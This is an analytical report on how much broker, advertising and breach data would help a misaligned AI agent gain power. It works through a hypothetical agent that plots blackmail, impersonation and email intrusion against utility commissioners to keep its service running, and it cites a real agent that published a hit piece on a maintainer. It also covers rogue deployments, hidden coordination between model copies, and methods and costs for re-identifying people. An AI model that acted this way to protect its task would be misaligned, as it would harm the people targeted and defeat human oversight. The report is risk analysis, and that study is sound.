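# How far commercial and leaked personal data would help a misaligned AI gain power without human help

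## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Commercial and leaked personal data are records about people that are traded by companies or have got out of the organizations that held them. They include records of phones' movements, advertising profiles and stolen customer databases, and together they describe most people in rich countries. Advertisers, armies, spies and criminals already use them. AI systems that act on the internet by themselves are newer possible users, and some researchers worry that these systems may come to act against their builders' wishes. The question is how much the data would help such a system gain power if no person knowingly helped it.

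Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can browse, write code, send messages and spend from an account) to keep an online service running. In three weeks the five members of a state utilities commission will vote on a rule that would cut the power to the data center where the service runs. Nobody has told the agent to interfere, but it concludes that the vote is the largest threat to its task and tries to stop it.

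Some facts about the five commissioners are public by design, such as how each has voted, what they said in hearings, and who paid for their campaigns. The agent could perhaps buy others, such as a record of where their phones have been. An old breach might include a private email address or a medical bill. The agent could then write each commissioner the argument most likely to persuade them, or prompt customers to send letters. It could also threaten to publish something, pose as a colleague, or try to get into an email account to see how the commissioners are leaning. These tactics require quite different facts, and the hearing transcripts might be the only useful data for tailoring arguments to each commissioner.

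A small version of this has already happened. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an AI agent because the project requires a human who understands any new code. According to the maintainer's public account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then published a personal attack to shame the maintainer into accepting the change. The agent's operator later came forward. The case shows an agent attacking a gatekeeper's reputation to reverse a decision, but it is much weaker evidence about bought or stolen data, because an open-source maintainer works in public under a name anyone can look up.

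### Misaligned AI and takeover

The agent in the commission example is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers and users intend. Here, a system has a "goal" if its actions tend toward some outcome across many circumstances, so that when one route is blocked it tries another. This doesn't imply that the system has feelings or is conscious. Most misalignment is minor, such as when a coding agent deletes a failing test though its user wanted the bug fixed.

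An AI takeover is a much larger event, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains power over human affairs that people can no longer take back. If the agent stops the vote and the commission votes again a month later, that is not a takeover, because nobody has lost control. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a related term, "potentially rogue AI", for an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio defines his term by harm rather than by loss of control, and a takeover need not kill anyone.

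The usual argument for why an AI with an ordinary goal would seek power is that, whatever a system is trying to do, it will tend to do better with more money, computing power and access, and with fewer people able to stop it. Bengio argues more generally that being able to understand and control one's surroundings helps with so many goals that it arises naturally as a subgoal. The commission agent, for example, has no political aims, but five people stand in the way of keeping its service running. This is a tendency with exceptions, since a goal with narrow limits may give a system little reason to seek power, and a power grab that will probably fail is a poor means to most ends. Bengio grants that harm is possible but not certain, and replies that nobody yet knows how to build sufficiently aligned systems and that a large gap in power could amplify a slight misalignment.

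80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists seven ways an AI might gain power: hacking, getting money, persuading or coercing people, gaining wider social influence, developing new technology, improving its own capabilities, and acquiring the means of destruction. Personal data bears most directly on persuasion and coercion. It may also help with hacking, fraud and social influence, which often involve targeting particular people. It has little obvious use in developing new technology, so an AI that took a mostly technical route might hardly need it.

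One reader of the 80,000 Hours article objected that takeover stories give the AI something close to omniscience. The reader argued that the AI will make mistakes because nobody has ever tested a plan to subjugate all of humanity, and that rival AIs will have time to appear if it accumulates power slowly. Files on millions of people seem to supply some of the knowledge the AI would lack, but they record what people did in ordinary life. An AI that tried to overpower those people would need to know what they would do in a situation none of them had been in before.

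### What "without human help" means

"Without human help" means without a witting collaborator, a person who knowingly helps an AI pursue its own ends. The phrase can't rule out all human involvement, because almost everything an agent does online passes through somebody's business. A data broker (a company that sells facts it has collected or inferred about people it has no direct dealings with) may sell the agent a file. A platform may carry its advertisements, and a gig worker may read out a statement at the commission's hearing for a fee. They are unwitting helpers if they do not know what the task is for or who is asking.

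Unwitting helpers, such as gig workers, need a category of their own. Ignoring their part would make data look more powerful than it is, because some of the work needed a person to be physically present, while counting them as accomplices would mean that almost no AI ever acts alone. They also differ greatly from witting collaborators in practice. A witting collaborator can improvise, lie for the AI, lend it a legal identity, and carry on after somebody gets suspicious. An unwitting helper does a limited job and may well quit or call the police once it starts to look odd.

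Operators and coerced people are borderline cases. Somebody starts every agent, including the matplotlib agent, but a person who starts an agent and then stops paying attention is no more a collaborator than the company that hosts it. An operator who reads the agent's plan and lets it go ahead is a collaborator. A commissioner who gives in to an anonymous blackmailer, believing the blackmailer to be human, is an unwitting helper, while one who obeys knowing that an AI is behind the threat is a witting collaborator, however reluctant. In the latter case, the AI would have used data to gain a human accomplice. Data and human help are therefore not wholly separate resources, and a fair comparison has to start from an AI that has no accomplice yet.

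### Marginal leverage

Personal data could turn up at every stage of a successful scheme and still have contributed nothing to it. The right measure is therefore marginal leverage: how much a resource raises an AI's chance of reaching a goal, with its abilities and other resources held fixed. For personal data,

marginal leverage = P(success with the data) − P(success without it),

where the same AI, with the same money and access, appears in both terms. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of stopping the vote using public records alone, and a 12 percent chance once it also has a purchased file on each commissioner. (Both figures are invented.) The files are then worth two percentage points, however alarming their contents.

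By this measure, the amount of data and its sensitivity matter only where they change the odds. A record of a commissioner's illness could seriously harm the commissioner but give the agent nothing it can use. The name of the aide who drafts the commissioner's briefings is mundane, but it might be more useful to the agent.

Data also adds nothing if the AI could infer or find the same information itself. If a commissioner has said in three hearings that household bills worry her, the AI learns nothing new from an advertising profile that marks her as price-conscious. This makes it hard to predict whether data will matter more or less as AI improves. A more capable system can guess more from public text, which makes the purchased file redundant. But it can also connect and interpret records that a weaker system could not use, which makes the same file more useful. Both effects are plausible,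 and which is larger may depend on the use.

The answer also depends on the AI's goal. Personal data that helps an AI influence one vote would help it take over only if such gains added up faster than people could reverse them. A takeover would need many such successes, most of them against people who had begun to resist.

### From data to power in four steps

For a record about someone to become power over events, four things have to happen:

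1. The AI gets the data, whether by buying it, collecting it, downloading it or receiving it from a user.
2. It links the data to a person. A trail of locations or a row in a table is of little use against a commissioner until the AI knows that it belongs to that commissioner.
3. It infers something useful, meaning something that bears on the goal and that it did not already know.
4. It acts on the inference, and the action works. The message has to reach its target and persuade, or the threat has to frighten, or the account has to open.

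A failure at any step stops the chain. The chance of getting all the way through is the product of the four chances, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(all four) = P(get) × P(link, once got) × P(infer, once linked) × P(act, once inferred).

Multiplying the chances of four steps at 80 percent each gives an overall chance of about 41 percent. If any one of them drops to 10 percent and the others stay at 80, the overall chance falls to about 5 percent. So we can't infer much about power from a striking result on one step, such as a very accurate method for naming a phone's owner, until we also have numbers for the other three.

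The product can understate or overstate the danger. It describes a single attempt on a single person, and an AI that can try thousands of people may do well even with a very low success rate, as email fraud does. The commission agent has five targets and three weeks, so it gets few retries. Some failures also leave the agent worse off than before. A threat that reaches the wrong person, or reaches the right person but rests on a false inference, can alert people who can shut the agent down. Even for a chain that works, the product gives only the agent's chance of success with the data. Measuring how much the data helps still requires subtracting the agent's chance without it.

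### Where matters stand in December 2026

Agents now carry out long pieces of software work alone. The evaluation group METR measures this by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that agents were finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but in the commission example it has no similar way to test a message to a commissioner, and the vote happens only once, so the time horizons probably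 overstate what the same systems could do with people.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separates an agent's means (what harmful actions it could take) from its motive (whether it might attempt them) and its opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). The evaluators had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. They expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. Personal data would add to an agent's means, and perhaps to its opportunity if the data concerned the people guarding the agent, but it would not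 give the agent a motive.

The most direct recent judgment on misalignment came in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing.

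For personal data, the reason for that judgment matters more than the rating. A risk that is low because systems are not yet capable enough will rise as they improve, unless something else limits it, and whatever data is on the market by then will be available to them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

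No study has measured the whole question. Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI pursues power with and without files on the people in its way, and nobody could run a realistic one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", to put it generously, and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. An earlier Anthropic risk report set out eight pathways to catastrophe, none of which is about personal data. The closest to the commission example is the last, "Decision sabotage within major governments". The existing evidence covers single steps of the chain, and most of it was gathered for other purposes, on different people and with different systems. Combining it into one estimate requires assumptions that no experiment has yet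 tested.

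## What personal data could an AI buy, collect or be given?

Getting personal records is the first of the four steps from data to power. Companies already produce these records for advertising, credit decisions and background checks, so an AI would be joining an existing trade. How much it would gain depends on which records it seeks. A phone's movements, a guess at a household's income and a leaked Social Security number (the number US banks and agencies use to identify people) come from different sources, and they differ in how often they are wrong and how quickly they go out of date.

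### How one location reading reaches a buyer

Suppose one of the five utility commissioners has let a weather app use her location, and she opens it on her way to work. Her phone gives the app her latitude and longitude and the time. This data can then leave the app in two ways.

Many developers include in their apps a software development kit, a package of another company's code that supplies a feature or brings in revenue. Some of these kits send location readings to an outside company, labeled with the phone's advertising ID rather than a name. This ID is a resettable code that lets advertisers recognize the same device across apps.

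It can also leave through real-time bidding, the automated auction for an advertising slot. *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025) describes an exchange that connects platforms working for apps and websites with space to sell to platforms working for advertisers. When the weather app has a slot to fill, possible buyers receive a "bid request" containing the viewer's advertising ID, the time, the name of the app, the make of the phone and, if the owner has location sharing on, the phone's position. One bidder wins within a fraction of a second, but the losers have seen the same request. According to EFF, a digital rights group, thousands of real or fake ad-buying platforms may receive the data.

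In its complaint *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Mobilewalla, a data broker that bid in these auctions, kept the contents of bid requests even when it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. The company estimated that about 60 percent of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from bidding exchanges. It bought more data from other brokers, sometimes with phone numbers already matched to the advertising IDs, and licensed location data to advertisers, analytics firms and brokers.

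A reading may then be sold several more times. Gravy Analytics, another broker, bought data from suppliers who may have bought it from others, and its subsidiary Venntel sold data to government customers, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc*. The app's developer may not know about these sales. When reporters led by the German news site netzpolitik.org found users of the dating app Hornet in a broker's files, the app's company told them it could not explain how the data had got there (*New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking*).

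### How much location data there is, and how good it is

The best-known measure of the volume of bidding broadcasts comes from *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). ICCL put the number of broadcasts about people in the United States and Europe at 178 trillion a year. That is 747 a day for the average American and 376 for the average European. Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the United States. The figures come from a confidential industry source, so outsiders can't check them, and ICCL considers them low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. The broadcast counts are also a poor guide to how much anyone learns, because a few hundred broadcasts in an evening may all describe the same phone in the same place.

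Brokers' holdings are more informative. Mobilewalla estimated it had collected more than two billion advertising IDs in two and a half years. Its yearly counts of IDs that came with a location add up to about 620 million, so fewer than a third of the IDs can have had a location. Gravy Analytics and Venntel claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, or about 17 per device. The broker's file in which the reporters found Hornet's users covered one day in 2024 and held 380 million locations for 47 million advertising IDs, or about eight each. These are averages, and a few apps that send data often probably account for much of the total.

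The positions vary widely in accuracy. Some 40,000 apps appeared in that one-day file, but fewer came with precise locations. For most, the position seemed to come from the phone's internet address, which gives only a rough area. Gravy Analytics told customers that its signals should have at least five decimal places, and the FTC takes this to mean precision of about one meter, enough to tell which room someone is in. That reading is generous, because decimal places reflect how finely a supplier records a position, not how well the phone measured it, and phones do worse indoors. Mobilewalla claimed precision only to within a radius of 25 meters, which is still enough to pick out many individual buildings.

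Whether the data covers a particular person depends on luck. For *Targeting the EU*, netzpolitik.org and its partners analyzed two free samples containing about 278 million phone locations in Belgium. A campaigner in Brussels volunteered her advertising ID, and they found one location reading for her. A Belgian journalist who tries to avoid tracking appeared several times, at home and on holiday. The reporters also warn that brokers sometimes add fake IDs to make their files look bigger. Gravy Analytics advertised that a company would find 60 percent of its customers in the broker's database. This is a sales claim about shoppers, but if the rate held for the five utility commissioners, the agent could expect to find three of them.

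Location data on the market is usually recent but not live. Lawfare describes data that buyers receive 24 to 72 hours after collection. Gravy Analytics offered data from as recently as the previous 48 hours and at least three years of history, and Mobilewalla advertised more than five years of history. An AI agent with three weeks before a vote could therefore use this data to learn a commissioner's routine, but not her current location.

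### Broker files

Data brokers combine public records, phone locations and tracking on websites and in apps into a profile of each consumer, according to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), an assessment of brokers' compliance with California law. Brokers also buy companies' records of their customers. General Motors, for example, sold two brokers its customers' driving data without the customers' consent, and the brokers turned it into risk scores for car insurers.

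In a Duke University study, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) searched the websites of 533 brokers and bought lists of service members, veterans and their relatives from three of them. Every list had names and contact details. Some also gave income, net worth, credit rating, political affiliation, religion, the ages of children, an interest in gambling, or which of 15 health conditions the person had. The data cost well under a dollar a person. Some of the rules on such sales have since changed, so the study is best read as a record of what brokers were willing to sell at the time.

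A file's accuracy depends on where each field came from. Facts copied from official records are fairly accurate. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compared two large property-data brokers with county records in three jurisdictions and found that sale prices differed substantially in 1 to 2 percent of matched sales of single-family homes. The audit also found substantial gaps in coverage. Brokers often buy data from one another, so one broker's mistake can appear in several others' files.

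Fields that a broker has inferred, or bought from someone who inferred them, are much less certain. One seller in the Duke study promised at least 90 percent accuracy, but apparently checked only whether the email addresses worked. The researchers did not contact anyone on the lists, so the study shows that a broker will sell data marking a stranger as having an illness, but not how often that data is correct.

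### Advertising profiles

An advertising profile is the set of interests, traits and categories that advertising companies attach to a person or device. Gravy Analytics offered more than 1,100 categories, including "Early Risers" and "Political Activist", and claimed to have placed over 250 million advertising IDs in at least one. It inferred the categories from where phones went, so a phone that showed up at toy stores and children's events could be labeled "Stay-at-Home Parents", presumably even if it belonged to a grandfather.

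Several studies have tested how often such labels are right. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How effective is third-party consumer profiling?*, examined more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. On average, a person selected using the profiles was between 0 and 77 percent more likely to have the desired trait than a person selected at random. These gains are relative, so if one person in ten has the trait, even a 77 percent improvement means that fewer than two in ten of the people selected have it.

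The results were worse for a rarer trait that is closer to what a power-seeking AI might want to know. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) bought audiences of "IT decision-makers", people with a say in which technology their employer buys, from five leading brokers. When they surveyed people with this label, between 9 and 18 percent had any say in such purchases, depending on the broker. Among random visitors to the same network of websites and apps, the figure was 16 percent, so using the labels was no better than picking visitors at random.

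Two of the five brokers supplied lists with names, so the researchers could look people up on LinkedIn and similar sites. They could match the name and employer for about 70 percent of the entries, but the job title for only 16 to 17 percent and the location for 22 to 26 percent. Some mismatches are not the broker's error, since people neglect their LinkedIn pages and describe the same job in different words. Even so, these lists would have been a poor guide to who does what inside an organization.

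That fieldwork dates from 2019 and 2020, but there is little sign that profiles have improved. Neumann told The Record that many brokers' profiles were no better in 2024 than eight years earlier (*'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*). In the same article, the chief privacy officer of Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, calls the company's inferences "informed guesses". A former advertising executive had seen one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. She blamed the incentives, since brokers can make more money from a person who appears in more categories. When researchers in California asked brokers for the data held on them, some brokers sent contradictory interests and several possible age ranges, and two wrongly inferred that a researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish (*Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*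 (2025)).

Advertisers can accept this because targeting that is slightly better than chance is still profitable across a million viewers. The commission agent has only five targets, and a letter that mentions children a commissioner doesn't have is worse than one that doesn't mention children. An AI could compare several sources on each person and discard conflicting details, which most advertisers don't bother to do. That would catch some errors, but not the ones that brokers have copied from each other.

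### Breach data

Breach data are records stolen or leaked from an organization and passed on outside its control. Data brokers are attractive targets for thieves because they have already gathered so much personal data in one place.

In early January 2025, hackers said they had broken into Gravy Analytics and would publish all of its location data unless it paid a ransom by January 24. The company confirmed the breach within days, as Sherman (2025) recounts in *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*. The hackers posted samples as proof. According to Kaspersky's *Geolocation data brokers*, a researcher who analyzed one found about 30 million records from around the world, most of them only days old. The reported total of more than 200 billion records was scaled up from that sample to the 10 terabytes the hacker claimed to have, so it depends on that claim being true.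 Later that month the FTC (2025) finalized an order restricting the company's sale of sensitive location data, but the order could not affect copies that thieves already held.

The breach of National Public Data, a background-check company, exposed more durable records. A seller offered the data in April 2024, and someone else posted much of it for anyone to download that August. In *Inside the 3 Billion People National Public Data Breach*, Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people whether their details have leaked, examined the files. He found names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and many people confirmed that their entries were genuine. TechRadar's *National Public Data says "only" 1.3 million users at risk* adds that the data went back more than 30 years and included past addresses and family connections.

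Estimates of the size of this breach differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mostly because they count different things. Beyond Identity's *National Public Data tells officials only 1.3M people affected by intrusion* reports one estimate from Atlas Data Privacy, a company that removes people's details from brokers' files.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | Rows of data | The seller's claim |
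| 2.7 billion | Rows in the two main files | Hunt |
| 899 million | Different Social Security numbers, extrapolated from samples | Hunt |
| 272 million | Different Social Security numbers, counted | Atlas Data Privacy, in Beyond Identity |
| 1.3 million | People affected | The company's filing in Maine, in TechRadar |

Hunt's extrapolation is almost certainly too high, because one person could appear in many parts of the files and he would have counted them each time. The figure of 272 million is more plausible, though it includes people who died long ago. It would still mean that the files covered a large share of American adults.

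A second collection, also labeled as National Public Data, shows how inaccurate breach data can be. It held 134 million email addresses in more than a thousand jumbled files of uncertain origin. Hunt found one of his own addresses on 28 rows, with a stranger's name and two birth dates, in 1936 and 1967, neither close to his own. An AI that trusted those rows would have had the wrong name and age for him.

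A Social Security number or a mother's name from a breach stays useful for decades, but a leaked location from January 2025 is now of little use except as evidence of where somebody was then. Stolen passwords are a separate matter because they are valuable for the accounts they open.

### Buying

The Duke study is also the best public test of how hard it is to buy this data. The researchers approached 12 brokers. Five, including the three that eventually sold to them, asked for little more than payment details. Six insisted on a phone call first. Two balked because the team had no website or was not a verified company, and two wanted a nondisclosure agreement before sharing details of their data. One of the sellers mentioned an identity check but let the team skip it. When the researchers returned with an Asian web domain and an internet connection in Singapore, the same three brokers sold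 to them again.

Sherman told The Record that the result was "kind of the floor" for a foreign government, because spies can lie to sellers and set up shell companies, which his team did not do. The result may not be a floor for an AI acting alone. The Duke team were real people who could have signed a contract, and they had a university's money and its address on their invoices. An AI can write the emails and may well manage the phone call, but it has no legal identity and would have to pay from an account that belongs to someone else.

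The commission agent has an account because the company gave it one to spend from. It would therefore be buying in the company's name, and the purchase would appear on a statement that someone in the accounts department might read. An agent running without its developers' knowledge would leave no such record, but it would first need money and a plausible business to buy through. It could try to impersonate a real customer, but that is fraud and might fail. It could also pay an unwitting helper to place the order, and the identity check would then correctly confirm that the buyer is human.

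Free samples make payment less of an obstacle. Brokers give them to prospective customers, and the netzpolitik.org reporters got all the location data described above that way. In the Belgian samples, they found 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament. But the broker chooses what goes into a sample, so it may not include the data the recipient needs.

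The same problem affects paid orders. Brokers mostly sell records by the thousand to customers who want a type of person. Duke researchers asked one broker for every active-duty service member in its records for Washington, Maryland and Virginia and got 4,951 names, a small fraction of the troops stationed there. A buyer looking for five particular people could pay for a large list and find none of them on it. Some services look up individuals by name, but much of their data comes from public records that the agent could read itself.

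### Collecting what is public

Only website owners' defenses against automated visitors would stop an AI from reading public pages. It could find the commissioners' official records, property records, and whatever the commissioners and their families have posted online. Public data is the cheapest kind and in some respects the best. Neumann and colleagues used the open web as the standard for checking job titles they had bought from brokers, and the brokers' lists failed the check.

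Public material is part of the baseline for measuring marginal leverage, because an AI could use it even without commercial or leaked data. It seldom includes things people keep to themselves, such as debts, diagnoses and where they spend their evenings. To learn those, an AI would need location data, a leak or somebody's private files.

### Using what has leaked

Leaked data suits an AI acting alone better than bought data does. The AI may not have to satisfy a seller or sign a contract, and it would pay nothing for a collection that someone has already posted publicly. It would still have to find a genuine copy, store it and make sense of it. Hunt had to unpack archives within archives to get at the 134 million email addresses, and ended up with 642 gigabytes in no consistent format. This is tedious for a person, but agents now do this kind of software work well. They would find it harder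 to check whether the information about a person is true.

An AI that relies on leaked data gets only what thieves happened to take and chose to release, and it can't order an update. The data might also leave out the people it most wants to find. Researchers who examined the National Public Data files reported that everyone they looked for who had used a service to opt out of data brokers' files was missing. Officials and executives who expect trouble seem more likely than most people to use such services.

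### Getting access through a job

An AI may not need to buy, search for or steal personal data if its work already gives it access. People connect assistants to their email, calendars and documents so that the assistants can answer messages and find things. Companies likewise give agents access to customer databases. These records are current, already have names attached, and don't rely on guesses about people. Neumann and colleagues found a mild version of this advantage in advertising, where information that publishers had gathered from their own visitors identified IT decision-makers better than data brokers' audiences did.

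Access through a job makes the first of the four steps almost certain, largely completes the step of linking the data to a person, and may complete much of the third. A broker might sell the agent a guess that a commissioner is worried about household bills, but an assistant that manages her email could read what she wrote to a colleague about the vote, which would reveal far more than any file the agent could buy. Reading her email would not look suspicious, because that is part of the assistant's job.

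An AI's job gives it access to only some data. The commission agent can see its own company's customers, some of whom might be commissioners or their neighbors, but it cannot see the commission's email. Another copy of the same model might also be working as a commissioner's assistant, but the two copies would need to find each other, pass information between accounts that their operators keep separate, and have the same goal. Logs and access controls are partly meant to catch this kind of traffic, but it is uncertain how well they would work against a capable AI.

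An AI used for government work could get access to much more personal data. Agencies already buy commercial data. Venntel offered its public-sector customers tools for searching phone locations and following a single device over time, and Mobilewalla also supplied data for government purposes. Language models would make such collections far easier to search and interpret. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, relays a New York Times report that talks between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense collapsed after Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The department reportedly wanted to be able to collect and analyze "commercial bulk data on Americans, such as geolocation and web browsing data". Scott works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against such purchases, and the account describes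 what the department wanted permission to do without showing how much of it any agency already does.

Despite Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon can still turn to other companies' models. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (July 2026) warned that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gave it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. That debate is about what a government would do with an obedient AI, but a misaligned AI in the same position would have bulk location data and tools for searching it, without having to pass a broker's identity check. To use the data for its own ends, it would have to get results out of a system that its operators control, or act from inside by subtly distorting what it reported to the analysts who rely on it.

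Few AI systems will ever hold a job like that, but a great many will have access to somebody's inbox. An ordinary assistant with that access learns mostly about its own users and the people they work with. The commission agent would learn about the company's staff rather than the five commissioners. This would help it little in stopping the vote but more in staying switched on, because the staff are the people who can turn it off.

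## Can an AI work out who the records describe?

An email in a commissioner's inbox has her name on it, but a trail of her phone's locations usually has only an advertising ID, and her forum account may have only a nickname. Re-identification means working out which named person a supposedly anonymous record describes.

### Why a few facts are enough

Singling out one person among about 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of possible people, and 33 halvings reduce 8 billion to about one. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a person's sex supplies about one bit and a trait that one person in a thousand has supplies about ten. Bits from unrelated facts add up, so four unrelated one-in-a-thousand traits would be more than enough. Related facts add less. For example, once an AI knows which building someone works in,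 the employer's name rules out few more people.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. In a US zip code with 10,000 residents, half of them women, a woman picked at random has roughly an 84 percent chance of sharing her birth date with no other woman there, because 80 years contain about 29,000 possible dates. Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and sex together singled out 87 percent of the US population, as Lermen, Paleka and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names and linked some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of ratings for each person.

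People's movements are just as distinctive. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where people were at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of them in the records of 1.5 million phone users. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports that a later study of country-scale data still singled out up to 93 percent.

### From a unique record to a name

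Four points may pick out one location trail among 1.5 million, but finding out whose it is requires a second source that connects those places to a person. In a data broker's file, the advertising ID already distinguishes each phone from all the others, so the only difficulty is finding the owner's name.

Working out who location records describe used to be a serious obstacle. In 2007, John Krumm took two weeks of GPS readings from 172 drivers, estimated where each lived and looked the addresses up in a free online directory. He could name about 5 percent of the drivers. The software of the time was bad at turning coordinates into addresses, and the directory had no listing for 43 percent of the addresses the drivers gave as their homes.

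Thees and colleagues tried again with an AI agent. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, imitating the gaps and noise in a real broker's data. They searched the web themselves and judged that public sources were enough to name 25 of the 43. The agent named 18 of those 25 and gave a wrong name for one of the people the researchers had judged unfindable. On average, an attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

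Precision is the share of guesses that are right, here 18 of 19, or 95 percent. Recall is the share of all targets correctly named, which is 72 percent if we count only the 25 findable people as targets and 42 percent if we count everyone. An agent can usually raise its precision by not guessing when it is unsure, but this lowers its recall.

The Swiss agent did best with people listed in a public residential register. It had trouble with apartment buildings, because an address shared by 30 households leaves many candidates. Its data was also easier to work with than what many buyers would get. Every trail centered on the person's real home, whereas most apps in the one-day broker file that reporters examined seemed to supply only a rough position. But a real trail might include a club or church that confirms a guess, while the simulated trails had only invented leisure stops. The study shows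 that an agent can identify people from location trails, but a sample of 43 people from one country can't establish how often this would work for phone owners in general.

### Naming the owners of online accounts

The largest set of tests concerns text. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could link an anonymous profile to a real name without human guidance. They couldn't check guesses about accounts whose owners were unknown, and unmasking people who had chosen to stay anonymous would have harmed them. They therefore used the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, handles, personal websites and other details that would lead straight to the owner. Employers, universities and hobbies could stay. An agent with web search then tried to name the person.

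The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and it gave no name for nearly all the rest. That is 67 percent recall at 90 percent precision, for $1 to $4 a profile. But people who link to their LinkedIn page have little wish to hide, and they have probably revealed more about themselves than someone trying to stay anonymous, a bias the paper acknowledges. Two small groups of Reddit users were harder to identify. The agent named 13 of 25 academics, at 72 percent precision, and only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, at 90 percent. Many of the career posts discussed software work so generally that anyone in the field could have written them.

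A larger test started with known people and looked for their unknown accounts, as the commission agent would need to do. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system has four stages, called Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate. At 99 percent precision, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts, while an adapted version of the old Netflix method found 0.1 percent. Adding candidates reduced recall less than one might expect. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to 27 percent among 100 million, which is far beyond their data.

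The system matched far fewer people when they had revealed less about themselves. For another test, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users in two, with posts from the main film forum on one side and posts from smaller film forums on the other, and kept only the opinions about films. At 99 percent precision, the system correctly matched the two halves for 2.8 percent of users. The rate was 1.2 percent for users who had mentioned a single film on both sides and 17 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more. A better model can infer more from each detail, but it is still limited by how much a person has revealed.

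### Interviews, search histories and writing style

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some details. Within weeks, Li found 24 scientists who mentioned published work and linked six of them to particular publications, for less than 50 cents and about four minutes each (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

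Lermen and colleagues had an agent try to identify 33 of the scientists. They judged nine of its answers right and two wrong, and it named nobody in the other 22 cases. Scientists are unusually easy to identify, because their published papers describe the same projects as their interviews in much the same words. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 interviewees and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Both studies relied on checking matches by hand because there was no answer key.

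Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from the public biographies of people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so that they could check the models' answers. The five best model setups each correctly named 47 to 48 percent of these people. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models named that person 91 percent of the time, so most failures happened because the search never found the right person. Two of the five setups used models whose weights anyone can download and run, so a company monitoring its own service would not catch every such search.

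Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, studied clues that identify nobody on their own. They first reran the Netflix problem with 1,000 users. Given two slightly altered ratings per person, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the original method. Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method. They also gave an agent 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, and confirmed names for ten. Those 40 were among the most revealing of about 1.6 million, so this result is weak evidence about how often a typical history could be identified. From 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, the agent could name one person.

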